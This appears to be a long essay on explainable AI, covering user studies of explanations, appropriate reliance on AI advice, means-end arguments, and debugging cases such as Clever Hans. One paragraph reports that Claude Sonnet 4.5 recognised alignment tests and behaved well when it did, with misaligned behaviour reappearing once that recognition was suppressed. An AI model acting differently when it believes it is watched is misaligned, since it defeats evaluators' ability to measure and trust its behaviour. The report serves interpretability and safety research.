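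### Feeling informed

People's answers about whether an explanation helped appear to be a poor guide to what they have learned, although asking them is much easier than measuring it. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate explanations, and the ratings did not predict which ones improved the participants' performance.

Explanations without content provide a sharper test. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which someone asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if given no reason and 93% agreed if told "because I have to make copies", almost as many as for a real reason. When the person had twenty pages, no more people agreed when given this empty, or "placebic", reason than when given no reason.

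*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a similar experiment with chess. Online participants practised on up to ten puzzles that involved forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and pins (attacks on a piece that shields another), and an AI assistant recommended the right move after a mistake. One group received only the recommendation. A second also received an empty explanation, such as that the move was "the most advantageous". A third received a useful explanation, for example that the pawn would attack the king and rook together. Everyone then tried up to five new puzzles without help. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the experiment tests how people respond to explanations, not a method for generating them.

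The score for each puzzle combined speed and accuracy:

Score = 1 ÷ √(moves × seconds)

A player who needed two moves and 30 seconds would score 1 ÷ √60, or about 0.129.

| Explanation | Average score in practice | Average score on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

On the new puzzles, people given useful explanations scored significantly better than people given empty ones (p = 0.024). The questionnaire alone would not have shown this difference in learning, because the two groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or in how well they thought the assistant had explained its moves.

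This evidence is suggestive but has several weaknesses. Each group had only about 30 people, so the questionnaire could easily have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. Shymanski and colleagues excluded about 44% of the attempts at new puzzles because they were unfinished, slow or full of mistakes. Many of the remaining attempts came from the same people, and if the analysis treated them as independent, it overstated the significance of the result. Useful explanations also did not do significantly better than no explanation.

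Satisfaction was about the same in all three groups, so the experiment also did not confirm that any explanation is more satisfying than none, although the paper's abstract gives that impression. The researchers suspect that the explanations irritated people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. They cite a small earlier study by Eiband and colleagues, in which empty explanations in a nutrition app raised trust about as much as real ones.

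Professionals may have a similar problem. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44% of respondents said explanation methods had helped significantly, and another 32% said they had helped moderately. Yet 44% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and only 12% had run a user study. Some of those who reported benefits may have been right, for example because they had found and fixed a fault, but the survey can't separate them from those who merely found the explanations convincing.

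The academic literature offers little evidence on whether stakeholders learn anything from explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. The model classified 56% as claiming to evaluate faithfulness and only 11% as including a user study. These figures are approximate, since the model agreed with the researchers on 88% of 25 spot checks. The sample also excluded conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

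People are sometimes aware of their own confusion, however. For *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues interviewed 30 people about an Austrian algorithm that would have sorted job-seekers by their chances of finding work. Each participant received the same information, either as text, in conversation with a researcher, or through an interactive web page. They then had to explain how the algorithm would treat a job-seeker and why it would rank a woman with caring responsibilities below an otherwise similar man without them.

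Schmude and colleagues looked for six signs of understanding, including the ability to explain the system, apply the information and see it from other perspectives. No participant showed all six, although several showed up to four in one answer. Participants who received text had more trouble than the others, and one of them, a car mechanic, said he had only "halfway understood it". The researchers found few people who didn't realise that they had not understood. They caution that this lack of awareness is hard to distinguish from an inability to apply what one knows, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common it is.

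The interviews also can't show that conversation was what helped. The list of participants includes three unemployed people in the conversation group and none in the text group, which could explain why the conversation group showed more empathy with job-seekers. That group also talked more, which gave the researchers more opportunities to find signs of understanding. It would still be sensible for a lender's staff to ask applicants to repeat an explanation in their own words, as the interviewers did, since this may reveal a misunderstanding while someone is there to correct it.

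### Following a system when it is right

Another way to test whether people have learned something is to watch what they do with the system's advice. Someone who knows why a system answers as it does should be better at noticing its mistakes. They would then rely on it appropriately, meaning that they follow its advice when it is right and overrule it otherwise.

Accuracy alone doesn't measure whether a stakeholder has learned anything from an explanation. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications, and the model recommends the right decision in 80 of them. Without explanations, the officer follows 80% of the good recommendations and 60% of the bad ones, making 64 + 8 = 72 correct decisions. With explanations, the officer follows 90% of the good recommendations and 80% of the bad ones, making 72 + 4 = 76 correct decisions. The officer's accuracy improved only because the officer deferred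 more to a model that is usually right, and the officer became worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. An officer who followed every recommendation without reading it would make 80 correct decisions.

Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues (2021) designed an experiment to avoid this problem in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* They used an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that participants would not automatically do better by deferring to it. Participants judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test. Working with the AI made them more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

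In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see the model's formula were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the extra information overloaded them. People also followed the simple, visible model no more closely than the other models. Improving people's ability to predict a model therefore doesn't always help them use it.

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. It covers 106 experiments with 370 effect sizes. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone, but about 0.64 standard deviations better than people without AI. They fell short of the better one most clearly on decision-making tasks. Whether the AI gave explanations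 made no significant difference.

These averages suggest that the kinds of explanation in use at the time of the experiments had no large, general benefit for decisions. They don't rule out benefits in particular cases, because they combine many different tasks and types of explanation. The benchmark is also demanding, because when the AI is much better than the person, almost any human interference lowers performance. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most people had used systems as capable as today's.

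The results for trust look better. In a 2025 meta-analysis of 90 studies, Atf and Lewis found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. But more trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. Páez points out that trust also depends on a person's interests and tolerance for risk, so two people who understand a system equally well could reasonably trust it to different degrees. Nearly 59% of the practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues named enhancing trust as a goal of their explanations, but a convincing but false explanation could also increase trust.

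### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

A promising reply to these results is that most of the explanations in the experiments didn't help anyone check the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's recommendation. A highlighted word in a beer review shows what influenced the model, but people still have to read the review to find out whether the model was right.

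*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 participants, using a task in which an AI recommends the exit to a maze. Someone who sees only the recommended exit has to solve the maze to check it, while someone who sees the proposed path only has to trace it and look for walls. The researchers proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. Consistent with this, over-reliance varied with the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation, and the money offered for a correct answer. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they saved people enough work.

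This account explains the disappointing results better than the view that people are simply too trusting. It also fits the photocopier experiment, in which people paid more attention to the reason when the request would inconvenience them more. The main reservation is that a path through a maze is unusually easy to check once someone has drawn it, and many real decisions are harder to check.

For example, if a lending model recommends refusing an applicant because of a missed payment, the loan officer can check the applicant's bank statements and may find that the payment arrived on time. But the officer can't check whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. Neither an attribution nor the model's full formula helps with this, and even the repayment records of similar borrowers would leave the individual case uncertain.

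Appropriate reliance is also an imperfect test of whether someone has learned about the system. A person can verify a path through a maze without knowing how the AI found it, and the path would be just as useful if the AI had found it by luck. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly concede that an explanation may not need to be faithful if the user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. Under the working definition, the person who verifies the path has good evidence for an answer, which may be all they wanted, but no explanation of the system's behaviour.

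## The argument that explanations are means to other ends

Someone who checks an AI's path through a maze may want only the way out, not an account of how the AI found it. Several philosophers and computer scientists think that requests for explanations are usually like this, in that people ask for an explanation because they expect it to help with something else, such as getting a loan or fixing a fault. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

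1. People ask for explanations because they lack something that they need for a purpose.
2. What makes an explanation good varies with that purpose.
3. People can achieve some of these purposes without an explanation.
4. Therefore, people should choose and judge explanations by how well they serve the purpose.

### What the person asking lacks

The first premise comes mainly from *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), in which Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argue that interpretability is needed because people specify problems incompletely. A lender can train a model to predict defaults accurately, but can't write down everything else it wants, such as fairness to every kind of applicant. A model that met a complete specification would be good enough, but because the lender's specification is incomplete, someone has to look at how the model reaches its decisions.

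Doshi-Velez and Kim also list systems that they think need no explanation: ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Either mistakes have no serious consequences, or engineers have studied and tested the problem so thoroughly that people trust the system without one. Mucsányi and colleagues reply that the list ignores who would receive the explanation. Someone who posts a letter may not care how a machine reads the postcode, but the engineer who repairs it does. This supports the first premise, because it implies that the need for an explanation depends on a person's purpose as well as on the type of system.

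A person who asks for an explanation may want something other than information. Mucsányi and colleagues cite psychological research in which people ask for explanations for two main reasons: to resolve a contradiction between their beliefs and what they observe, and to manage social interaction, for example by influencing what someone else does. An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may already know the answer and be asking the lender to reconsider, in which case even an excellent explanation wouldn't give the applicant what they want.

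### Different purposes, different explanations

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) distinguish six purposes for explanations in *Artificial intelligence explainability*. They suggest that each purpose calls for explanations of a particular scope (one decision or the whole model) at a particular time. The table applies their scheme to the loan example.

| Purpose | Explanation it calls for | Loan example |
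|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Any scope, at any time | Anyone wants to know what the score takes into account |
| Compliance | The whole model before use, single decisions during and after use | A regulator checks how the lender treats missed payments |
| Confidence | The whole model before use, a single decision at the time | A loan officer decides whether to follow a recommendation |
| Consent and control | A single decision, at the time | An applicant decides whether to accept an automated offer |
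| Challenge | A single decision, afterwards | The refused applicant disputes the missed payment |
| Continual improvement | Both scopes | An engineer corrects a penalty that is too large |

McDermid and colleagues consider clarity a prerequisite for the other five, so it seems more like a first step than a separate purpose. They drew the table's categories from their own experience with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for empirical research to confirm the links it proposes between stakeholders and purposes.

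The second premise doesn't depend on the exact categories, however. An explanation that takes an hour to compute might suit a regulator reviewing a self-driving car, but it would be useless to a driver who has a few seconds to take back control.

### Reaching the goal by another route

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) is the main source of the third premise. According to Buchholz's *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she argues that words like "interpretability" lack precise definitions and hide people's real goals, such as safety and non-discrimination. She calls these "fundamental goals" and thinks researchers who start from them will find a wider range of solutions than those who start by asking how to explain a model.

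Non-discrimination is a good test of the third premise. Suppose the lender approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another. A regulator can discover this gap by counting, without an explanation of any decision. The lender could also try different formulas until the gap closed, without learning what had caused it. But the regulator may need to know the cause to decide whether the gap amounts to discrimination. If the gap arises because one group has more missed payments, the regulator will also want to know whether those records are accurate and whether they predict default equally well in both groups. So the third premise is true of detecting the gap and perhaps of closing it, but less clearly true of judging whether it is discriminatory.

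Other philosophers have made similar arguments. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, considers opacity in medical AI a problem only insofar as it may make it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients or to help clinicians decide well with it. He examines an alternative to explanation called reliabilism, which roughly means trusting a model because of its record of being right. Scott Robbins argues that a general requirement to explain AI would deny people its benefits in many low-risk uses.

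Robbins also argues that an explanation helps only if we already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision, and that if we know that, we could program the decision by ordinary means and wouldn't need machine learning. This seems too strong, because people can often recognise an unacceptable consideration without being able to list all the acceptable ones, let alone weigh them. A loan officer would know that owning a red car is no reason to refuse a loan, but might not know how many points to subtract for a missed payment.

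### Working backwards from the goal

Buchholz develops the argument into a rule for choosing methods. He starts from means-end epistemology, a theory that evaluates ways of forming beliefs by the goals they serve. Its central principle is that, given an epistemic end (a goal about what someone believes, knows or understands), people ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers that end.

In his example, Anne believes that a lender refused her because her salary is too low, when the real reason was transposed digits in her application. If her goal is to hold only true beliefs, she ought to adopt means that lead her to replace this false belief with the true one. The "ought" is conditional, because a person without this goal need not adopt the same means.

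Buchholz first describes the field as providing instruments that produce "explanations of topic *t* for stakeholder *s*". The topic and the stakeholder determine the epistemic end, and the instrument is the means. For example, LIME's local approximations explain predictions in one region of the data to people who operate a system or use it to make decisions. Counterfactual statements explain the relation between input and output to the person the decision is about.

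The topic matters even when the stakeholder stays the same. Buchholz compares two methods that both write sentences for a system's users. Hendricks and colleagues' method explains why a classifier labelled a bird a Western grebe by naming visible features that distinguish it from similar birds, such as its long white neck. Kim and colleagues' method explains a self-driving car's behaviour with sentences based on the system's internal attention, for example that the car is driving forward because its lane is clear. The sentences look much alike, but the first method describes evidence in the picture that fits the output, while the second is meant to report what happened inside the system. The first method would therefore not suit an engineer who wanted to know what the classifier had attended to.

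Buchholz then adds the reason for wanting the explanation, making the full phrase "explanations of topic *t* for stakeholder *s* to achieve goal *g*". One finds a suitable method by working backwards from the goal. If the refused applicant wants to correct a mistake in the lender's records, they need to know which recorded facts the refusal depended on. A letter naming the missed payment and its date would be suitable. The lender's formula alone wouldn't help, because it doesn't include the date. If the same applicant wants to find out whether the lender's policy on missed payments is sensible, they need the size of the penalty and the evidence behind it, and the date is irrelevant.

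Brand, a researcher at Télécom Paris, makes a longer argument of this kind. He argues that explanations allow people to justify a course of action, that justification helps make them responsible for it, and that this responsibility gives them meaningful control over AI. He calls explainable AI a necessary input to such control. The argument depends on every step, and the first is doubtful. McDermid and colleagues point out that technical methods don't provide normative reasons, which show that a decision is a good one, so people have to supply those reasons themselves.

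Buchholz says that his account accommodates Krishnan's view, and it does explain why different goals need different explanations. But he assumes that working backwards from a goal always leads to an explanation. For some goals, it may lead to a comparison of approval rates or a thorough test of the model on new cases. He could reply that his subject is explainable AI, which doesn't include the question of whether to explain at all. That is reasonable, but a lender has to answer that question first.

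### Whether people ought to adopt every useful means

The "only if" half of the principle is hard to dispute. If an explanation does not further a goal, that goal is no reason to provide it. The "if" half, which requires people to adopt the means that further the end, has two problems.

Several means may serve the same end. The lender could tell the applicant what separated them from the neighbour with the same income by sending the formula with both sets of figures, an attribution that uses the neighbour as the reference, or a counterfactual about a clean record. Any one of these would work, so the lender doesn't have to send all three. Buchholz recognises that most ends have several suitable means and takes the principle to be about sets of means. It would then be clearer to say that people ought to adopt at least one member of the set.

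The other problem is cost. Buchholz says that people ought in principle to adopt an instrument even though privacy or proprietary software may prevent them. But usually the lender can adopt the instrument, at a price. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 refused applicants have a mistake in their records. A letter that names the missed payment costs £1 per applicant and leads 30 of the 50 to report the mistake. A phone call costs £15 and leads 40 to report it. Both further the goal of correcting mistakes. Calling instead of writing would uncover 10 more mistakes for an additional £14,000, or £1,400 each. Whether this is worth paying depends on how much harm a wrongful refusal does, which is not part of the principle.

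The lender might also find 45 of the mistakes for £500 by checking payment dates against a calendar of bank holidays, which would serve this goal better than either explanation. A more defensible principle is that people should choose an explanation for a goal only if it furthers the goal and no available alternative has a better balance of benefits and drawbacks. This principle is less elegant than Buchholz's and harder to apply, but it takes Krishnan's alternatives into account.

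### Understanding as the final goal

One objection to the argument is that some people simply want to understand. The refused applicant may be curious about how lending software works and have no plans to appeal or apply again. Under the working definition, an explanation includes coming to know why the system behaved as it did, so this applicant wants nothing beyond the explanation. This is a counterexample to the claim that people always want explanations for the sake of something else.

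Moshkovitz and colleagues generally press researchers to connect explanations with actions, but they concede that understanding what a model is doing may itself be the goal. They also largely exempt from this demand research on model internals that mainly aims at a scientific understanding of deep learning. Mucsányi and colleagues say that when scientists use machine learning to discover facts about the world, understanding and control are the end goal. Buchholz would treat understanding as a further epistemic end and the explanation as the means to it.

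The conclusion largely holds despite the counterexample. A curious applicant can still judge an explanation by whether it answers their question, so understanding can count as a purpose. But researchers can easily claim to have achieved it, because almost any method makes somebody feel that they understand. Researchers who name understanding as their goal should therefore state what people ought to be able to work out afterwards, such as how a second missed payment would affect an application.

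### Explanations that people owe to each other

A different objection is that decision-makers owe people explanations out of respect, even if nothing useful follows. Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, accepts that explanations are useful but argues that they are also valuable in themselves, because systems nobody can explain can be dehumanising. He gives three independent arguments for this, from participation, knowledge and actualisation. Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, treat explaining as a moral duty based on reciprocity, which they think gives a more complete moral picture than an account based on rights.

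One test of this objection is a case where the refused applicant is about to emigrate, can't appeal and will never apply again. An explanation would make no practical difference, but many people would probably feel that the lender still owes the applicant one if they ask. This intuition supports Colaner, but not decisively, because an explanation might relieve the applicant's worry that they had done something wrong, and a general habit of giving reasons might make lenders more careful with everyone else.

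Colaner's view is most plausible if explaining is *part of* treating someone with respect, as listening to them is, rather than a way to bring about respectful treatment later. The argument's first premise would then be incomplete, because a person could be owed an explanation they have no further use for. The second premise would be largely unaffected. Giving the applicant a printout of a billion weights wouldn't show them much respect, so even an explanation given out of respect has to suit the person who receives it.

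Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, may seem to belong on the same side, but her case is largely instrumental. One of her examples is Sarah Bax, a maths teacher in Washington, D.C. The city used a complex, proprietary model to evaluate teachers as an input to firing decisions, and Bax's colleagues couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh bases the right to explanation on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which combines three abilities:

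- To represent one's interests to the people who make the rules.
- To adapt one's behaviour to the rules in order to achieve one's goals.
- To hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness.

She thinks this interest is especially weighty in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. Her argument extends beyond algorithms, since a bureaucracy can be just as opaque. She describes explanations as a necessary means of protecting the interest, and works out what they should contain by asking what information would let people advocate for themselves.

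Her conditions for a right also resemble the repaired version of Buchholz's principle. The interest must be weighty, widespread and under threat, and explanations must protect it better than the alternatives without imposing too great a burden. If someone found a less burdensome way to protect self-advocacy equally well, that would weaken her argument for explanations, but it would not refute Colaner's claim that something is lost even then.

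Unlike a case-by-case calculation, a right to an explanation would prevent the lender from withholding one because a particular applicant seems unlikely to use it. The practice as a whole is still justified as a means to other ends. Whether people have such a right is controversial, and *No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, they do not.

### Purposes that people discover later

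Buchholz holds that we can judge whether a method is appropriate only if someone has first specified the end in enough detail. Specifying the end in advance is often unrealistic. The job-seeker described by Rohlfing and colleagues might find out what they wanted only during the conversation, and sometimes an explanation raises the question it then helps to answer.

In a medical example, McDermid and colleagues trained two neural networks to predict when intensive-care patients would be ready to come off a ventilator. On 231 test admissions, the networks were about equally accurate (86.5% and 87.1%). An attribution method then showed that the second network gave noticeable weight to age and gender. The first gave them almost none and relied more on things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of a patient's breaths. McDermid and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the first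 network is less biased, because preventing a model from using a characteristic rarely removes the risk of bias. But it would alert a regulator to possible bias that the accuracy figures didn't show.

Even if the purpose was to find out whether anything was wrong, that is too broad to select a method in the way Buchholz intends, because almost any method might reveal something. The objection to his demand for detail in advance therefore holds.

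Purposes still matter when people don't yet know what they need, because they can choose an explanation that would serve many purposes. The loan formula lets an applicant compare themselves with any neighbour, plan a future application and question the size of the penalty, whereas a single counterfactual has far fewer uses. People can also judge an exploratory explanation afterwards by whether it led them to anything that mattered.

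### False accounts that work

If an explanation is judged only by its results, a false explanation with good results would seem to be a good one. The invented letter about changes of address would be a good explanation if the lender only wanted the applicant to accept the refusal. Advait Sarkar, of Microsoft Research and the University of Cambridge, claims that models can be useful even when both the model and the explanation are incorrect.

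Part of the answer is that the lender and the applicant have different purposes. An applicant who believed the letter might stay at the same address for a year, apply again and get the same result. False accounts also tend to fail when someone has to act on the details. An engineer who believed the letter would look for a fault in how the system handles addresses, even though the formula doesn't use them.

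The difficult cases are those in which a false account helps the person it misleads. Suppose that someone with an income of 36 and one missed payment scores 1.44 − 0.5 = 0.94. The lender tells them that it refuses everyone with a missed payment. This is false, because an income of 37.5 would have been enough despite the missed payment. But the applicant believes the lender, waits until the missed payment disappears from their record, applies again and gets the loan.

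The explanation worked partly by luck. If the applicant's employer had offered a transfer with a pay rise of £1,500, the applicant might have turned it down without knowing that the pay rise would bring immediate approval. A true explanation of both routes to approval would have helped whether or not the offer came. People who care only about results therefore have a reason to generally prefer true explanations, since they rarely know in advance which details will matter. This doesn't prove that a true explanation is always more useful.

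This objection shows that a purpose can help someone choose among true explanations but can't rule out false ones. The working definition excludes the false rule because nobody gains knowledge from it, and ordinary morality gives the lender a further reason not to deceive people, but neither standard comes from the argument.

### What researchers say their methods are for

If the argument is broadly right, researchers who propose an explanation method should state its purpose. Moshkovitz and colleagues' classification of 617 papers from 2023 and 2024 gives some idea of how often they do. A language model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper's claims. Based on its answers, 77% of the papers proposed new methods, while only 11% formally defined their aim and only 11% included a user study.

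The 11% figure for definitions probably understates how often researchers have a purpose in mind. A purpose doesn't have to be formal, and 76% of the papers demonstrated or discussed a concrete downstream impact. But mentioning a possible use is easy, so the share of papers with a purpose clear enough to judge the method by is presumably between the two figures.

The labels are also uncertain. The 88% agreement between the researchers and the language model comes from 25 spot checks out of more than 12,000 answers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. An error rate of 12% could halve or double a category that contains only 11% of papers. The gap between 77% and 11% is large enough that it would probably remain if the errors were corrected, and conferences on computer vision and language processing showed similar broad trends.

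In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, the 34 respondents could choose several goals for their explanations:

- 58.8% wanted to understand patterns in data.
- 58.8% wanted to enhance trust.
- 52.9% wanted to debug models.
- 8.8% mentioned compliance with regulations.

These people could name their purposes, but it is less clear that those purposes guided their choice of method. When asked why they had picked a method, 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation and 47.1% cited popularity, while 29.4% cited rigorous research. In addition, 38.2% had trouble integrating explanations into their work. The sample is small, and as Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge, people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. We can infer little about banks from the low figure for compliance, which could be much higher there.

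Their remedy builds on Doshi-Velez and Kim's classification of evaluations into three kinds. In the first, experts use explanations in a real task, as when loan officers decide on applications. In the second, lay people do a simplified version of the task. In the third, researchers calculate some property of the explanation, such as how few features it mentions, without involving participants. The third kind is cheapest, but the calculated property may have no connection with usefulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose that researchers treat that connection as a hypothesis and use a calculated score only after showing that it predicts how well people perform a specific task.

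Moshkovitz and colleagues also respond to possible reasons for carrying on as before. One is that existing methods are too flawed to build foundations on, so it would be better to discard them and try new ones. They answer that foundations include goals and standards for future methods, not just theorems about existing ones. Another reason is that new methods bring quick, practical insights. They accept this benefit but consider it short-sighted to neglect the longer term.

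The third and most interesting reason is that working methods in deep learning came long before any theory, so clear concepts of explanation may also emerge from trial and error. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because anyone could see predictions improving, whereas explainability has none. This is a good objection to undirected trial and error, but it also suggests that researchers could make progress without first agreeing on definitions if they had practical tasks that showed which methods worked.

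### Usefulness in research on model internals

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team came to a similar conclusion about its own field in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from late 2025. The team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks. To measure progress, the team recommends "proxy tasks", which have objective results and track the real goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had got closer to that goal.

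The post's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers then subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. This showed that the perfect result depended at least partly on the model recognising the test. The finding counts as an explanation under the working definition, although the researchers had not reverse-engineered the network. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to this work as a case where a simple technique was more effective than complex ones.

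The team's own experience with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activity down into features, was less encouraging. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed the activity and how few features they needed. These figures improved, but the researchers found it hard to say what the improvement meant. They learned more from practical tests, such as one of their prediction that a classifier built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar kinds of data. The prediction turned out to be largely false.

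Judging methods by usefulness can lead researchers away from explanation altogether. In an interview recorded in July 2025, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective. A probe is a small classifier that uses a network's internal activity to detect, for example, whether a request is harmful. It can flag such a request without showing why the network behaved as it did. This is Krishnan's point in practice, and the DeepMind team accepts it. The team's post says that the new approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability and that the name doesn't matter.

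In the first comment below the post, a writer whom others in the thread call Richard defends basic understanding. He argues that important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity, and that planning for impact steers people away from them. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before developing them. One reply was that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, incremental work. Another was that curiosity also drove much of the AI research that created the risks.

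Richard's examples show that curiosity can produce very valuable results, but they are selected successes and don't show how often curious researchers spend years on something that leads nowhere, which is the DeepMind team's main worry. The two sides also disagree less than they first seem to. The team doesn't call ambitious reverse-engineering useless or want it to stop, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends exploratory projects driven by curiosity, as long as researchers limit the time they spend and eventually test their findings on a proxy task.

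This compromise seems sensible for researchers who claim that a method will help someone. It is less suitable for work whose value may take decades to appear, because there may be no proxy task for it yet. Cammarata's October 2026 claim that most neurons have one main meaning came from examining neurons, not from trying to solve a practical problem. The claim is disputed, but if it is correct, a fairly complete account of a network may be more attainable than the DeepMind team judged in 2025.

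## Explaining to find and repair faults

Debugging is a good test of whether explanations are useful, because it is fairly clear whether the engineer has removed the fault. More than half of the practitioners Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed used explanations for debugging. The data scientists Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about their unmet needs mostly struggled to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs. They also wanted to know which features they could drop (one had 60 and suspected that 5 might work as well), and some hoped explanations would help "narrow down where things are broken".

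### From a failure to a repair

Faults can enter at different points. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, distinguish faults in the training data, in the model's parameters, and in the input at the time of prediction. In each case, the engineer goes through roughly the same steps and needs to know something different at each one:

1. Notice or suspect a failure. The engineer must know what the output should have been, or at least that this output is surprising.
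2. Form a hypothesis about the cause. This takes knowledge of where the data came from and what tends to go wrong with it.
3. Test the hypothesis, perhaps with an explanation. The engineer must know how the explanation would look if the hypothesis were true, and how it would look if it were false.
4. Change the data, the features or the model. The engineer must know which of these caused the fault and what else depends on it.
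5. Test again, both on cases that the fault affected and on cases that the repair might have spoiled.

Explanations are most obviously useful at step 3. But people often hope they will also help with the first two steps, so that an engineer can look at a heat map and discover a problem nobody suspected.

An engineer can also inspect the data or run the model on altered inputs, which can itself yield an explanation under the working definition. So the practical question is whether specialised explanation methods help the engineer find faults that these simpler checks would miss, or find the same faults with less effort.

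### An income with its digits swapped

Suppose an applicant has an income of 52 and one missed payment. The correct score is 0.04 × 52 − 0.5 = 1.58, well above the cut-off of 1.0. But a clerk types the income as 25, so although nothing is wrong with the formula, the software calculates 0.04 × 25 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the lender refuses.

The reference applicant, with an income of 40 and no missed payments, scores 1.6, which is 1.1 more. Income contributes −0.6 to the difference and the missed payment contributes −0.5. This attribution is faithful and gives the larger share to the input that is wrong, but a letter that named income as the main reason would not reveal the fault. The applicant would probably conclude that the lender wants people who earn more than 52. An engineer would find nothing odd in the attribution either, because a low income is supposed to lower the score.

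If the letter includes the recorded income of 25, the applicant can see the fault, but the engineer, who doesn't know the true figure, can't. A counterfactual would also reveal the fault to the applicant, because someone who earns 52 and is told that 37.5 would have been enough can tell that something has gone wrong.

The lender could instead compare the typed incomes with payslips. This would find the same error without explaining any decision, and would also find errors that explanations of refusals would miss. If the clerk typed 52 for someone who earns 25 and has one missed payment, that person would get the loan and have no reason to ask why.

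To fix this, the lender would correct the record, rerun the application, and then check other applications the same clerk entered. Retraining the model would not help this applicant. But if swapped digits were common in the *training* data, the model might have learned too weak a link between income and repayment, and the lender would need to correct those records and retrain.

### The horse pictures and the pneumonia patients

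The best-known success for heat maps is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it. The researchers compared two image classifiers, a neural network and a model that used an older technique, on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses very accurately. But heat maps showed that the network relied mainly on the horse and rider, while the older model relied mainly on the lower left corner of certain pictures, where a tag named the picture's source.

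The researchers then looked through the collection and found that these tags appeared distinctively on horse pictures, about a fifth of which had one. Cutting the tag out weakened the older model's decision considerably but hardly changed the network's. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse".

The heat map suggested the hypothesis, the data supported it, and altering the pictures confirmed it. Test accuracy could not have revealed the fault, because the test pictures had the same tags. Someone could have found the tags by looking at the horse pictures, though apparently nobody had. Even then, they would not have known which of the two models used the tags.

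The fault was easier to find because the tag was common. If one horse picture in five has a tag, an engineer who examines heat maps for ten random horse pictures has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of seeing at least one tag. If only one picture in a hundred had a tag, the chance would be about 10%.

The neural network had a fault of its own, which was harder to find. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added at the edges to make the pictures square. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked for faults by inspecting heat maps for all 20 categories by eye, but had not noticed this one. They found it only after using software to group similar heat maps, which showed that the network recognised aeroplanes in several distinct ways. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

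Caruana and colleagues described the other famous case in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned readable rules, including one that asthma lowered a patient's risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals tended to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment improved their chances. But a hospital that sent these patients home because of the prediction would have put them in danger. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use it because it might have learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody could see.

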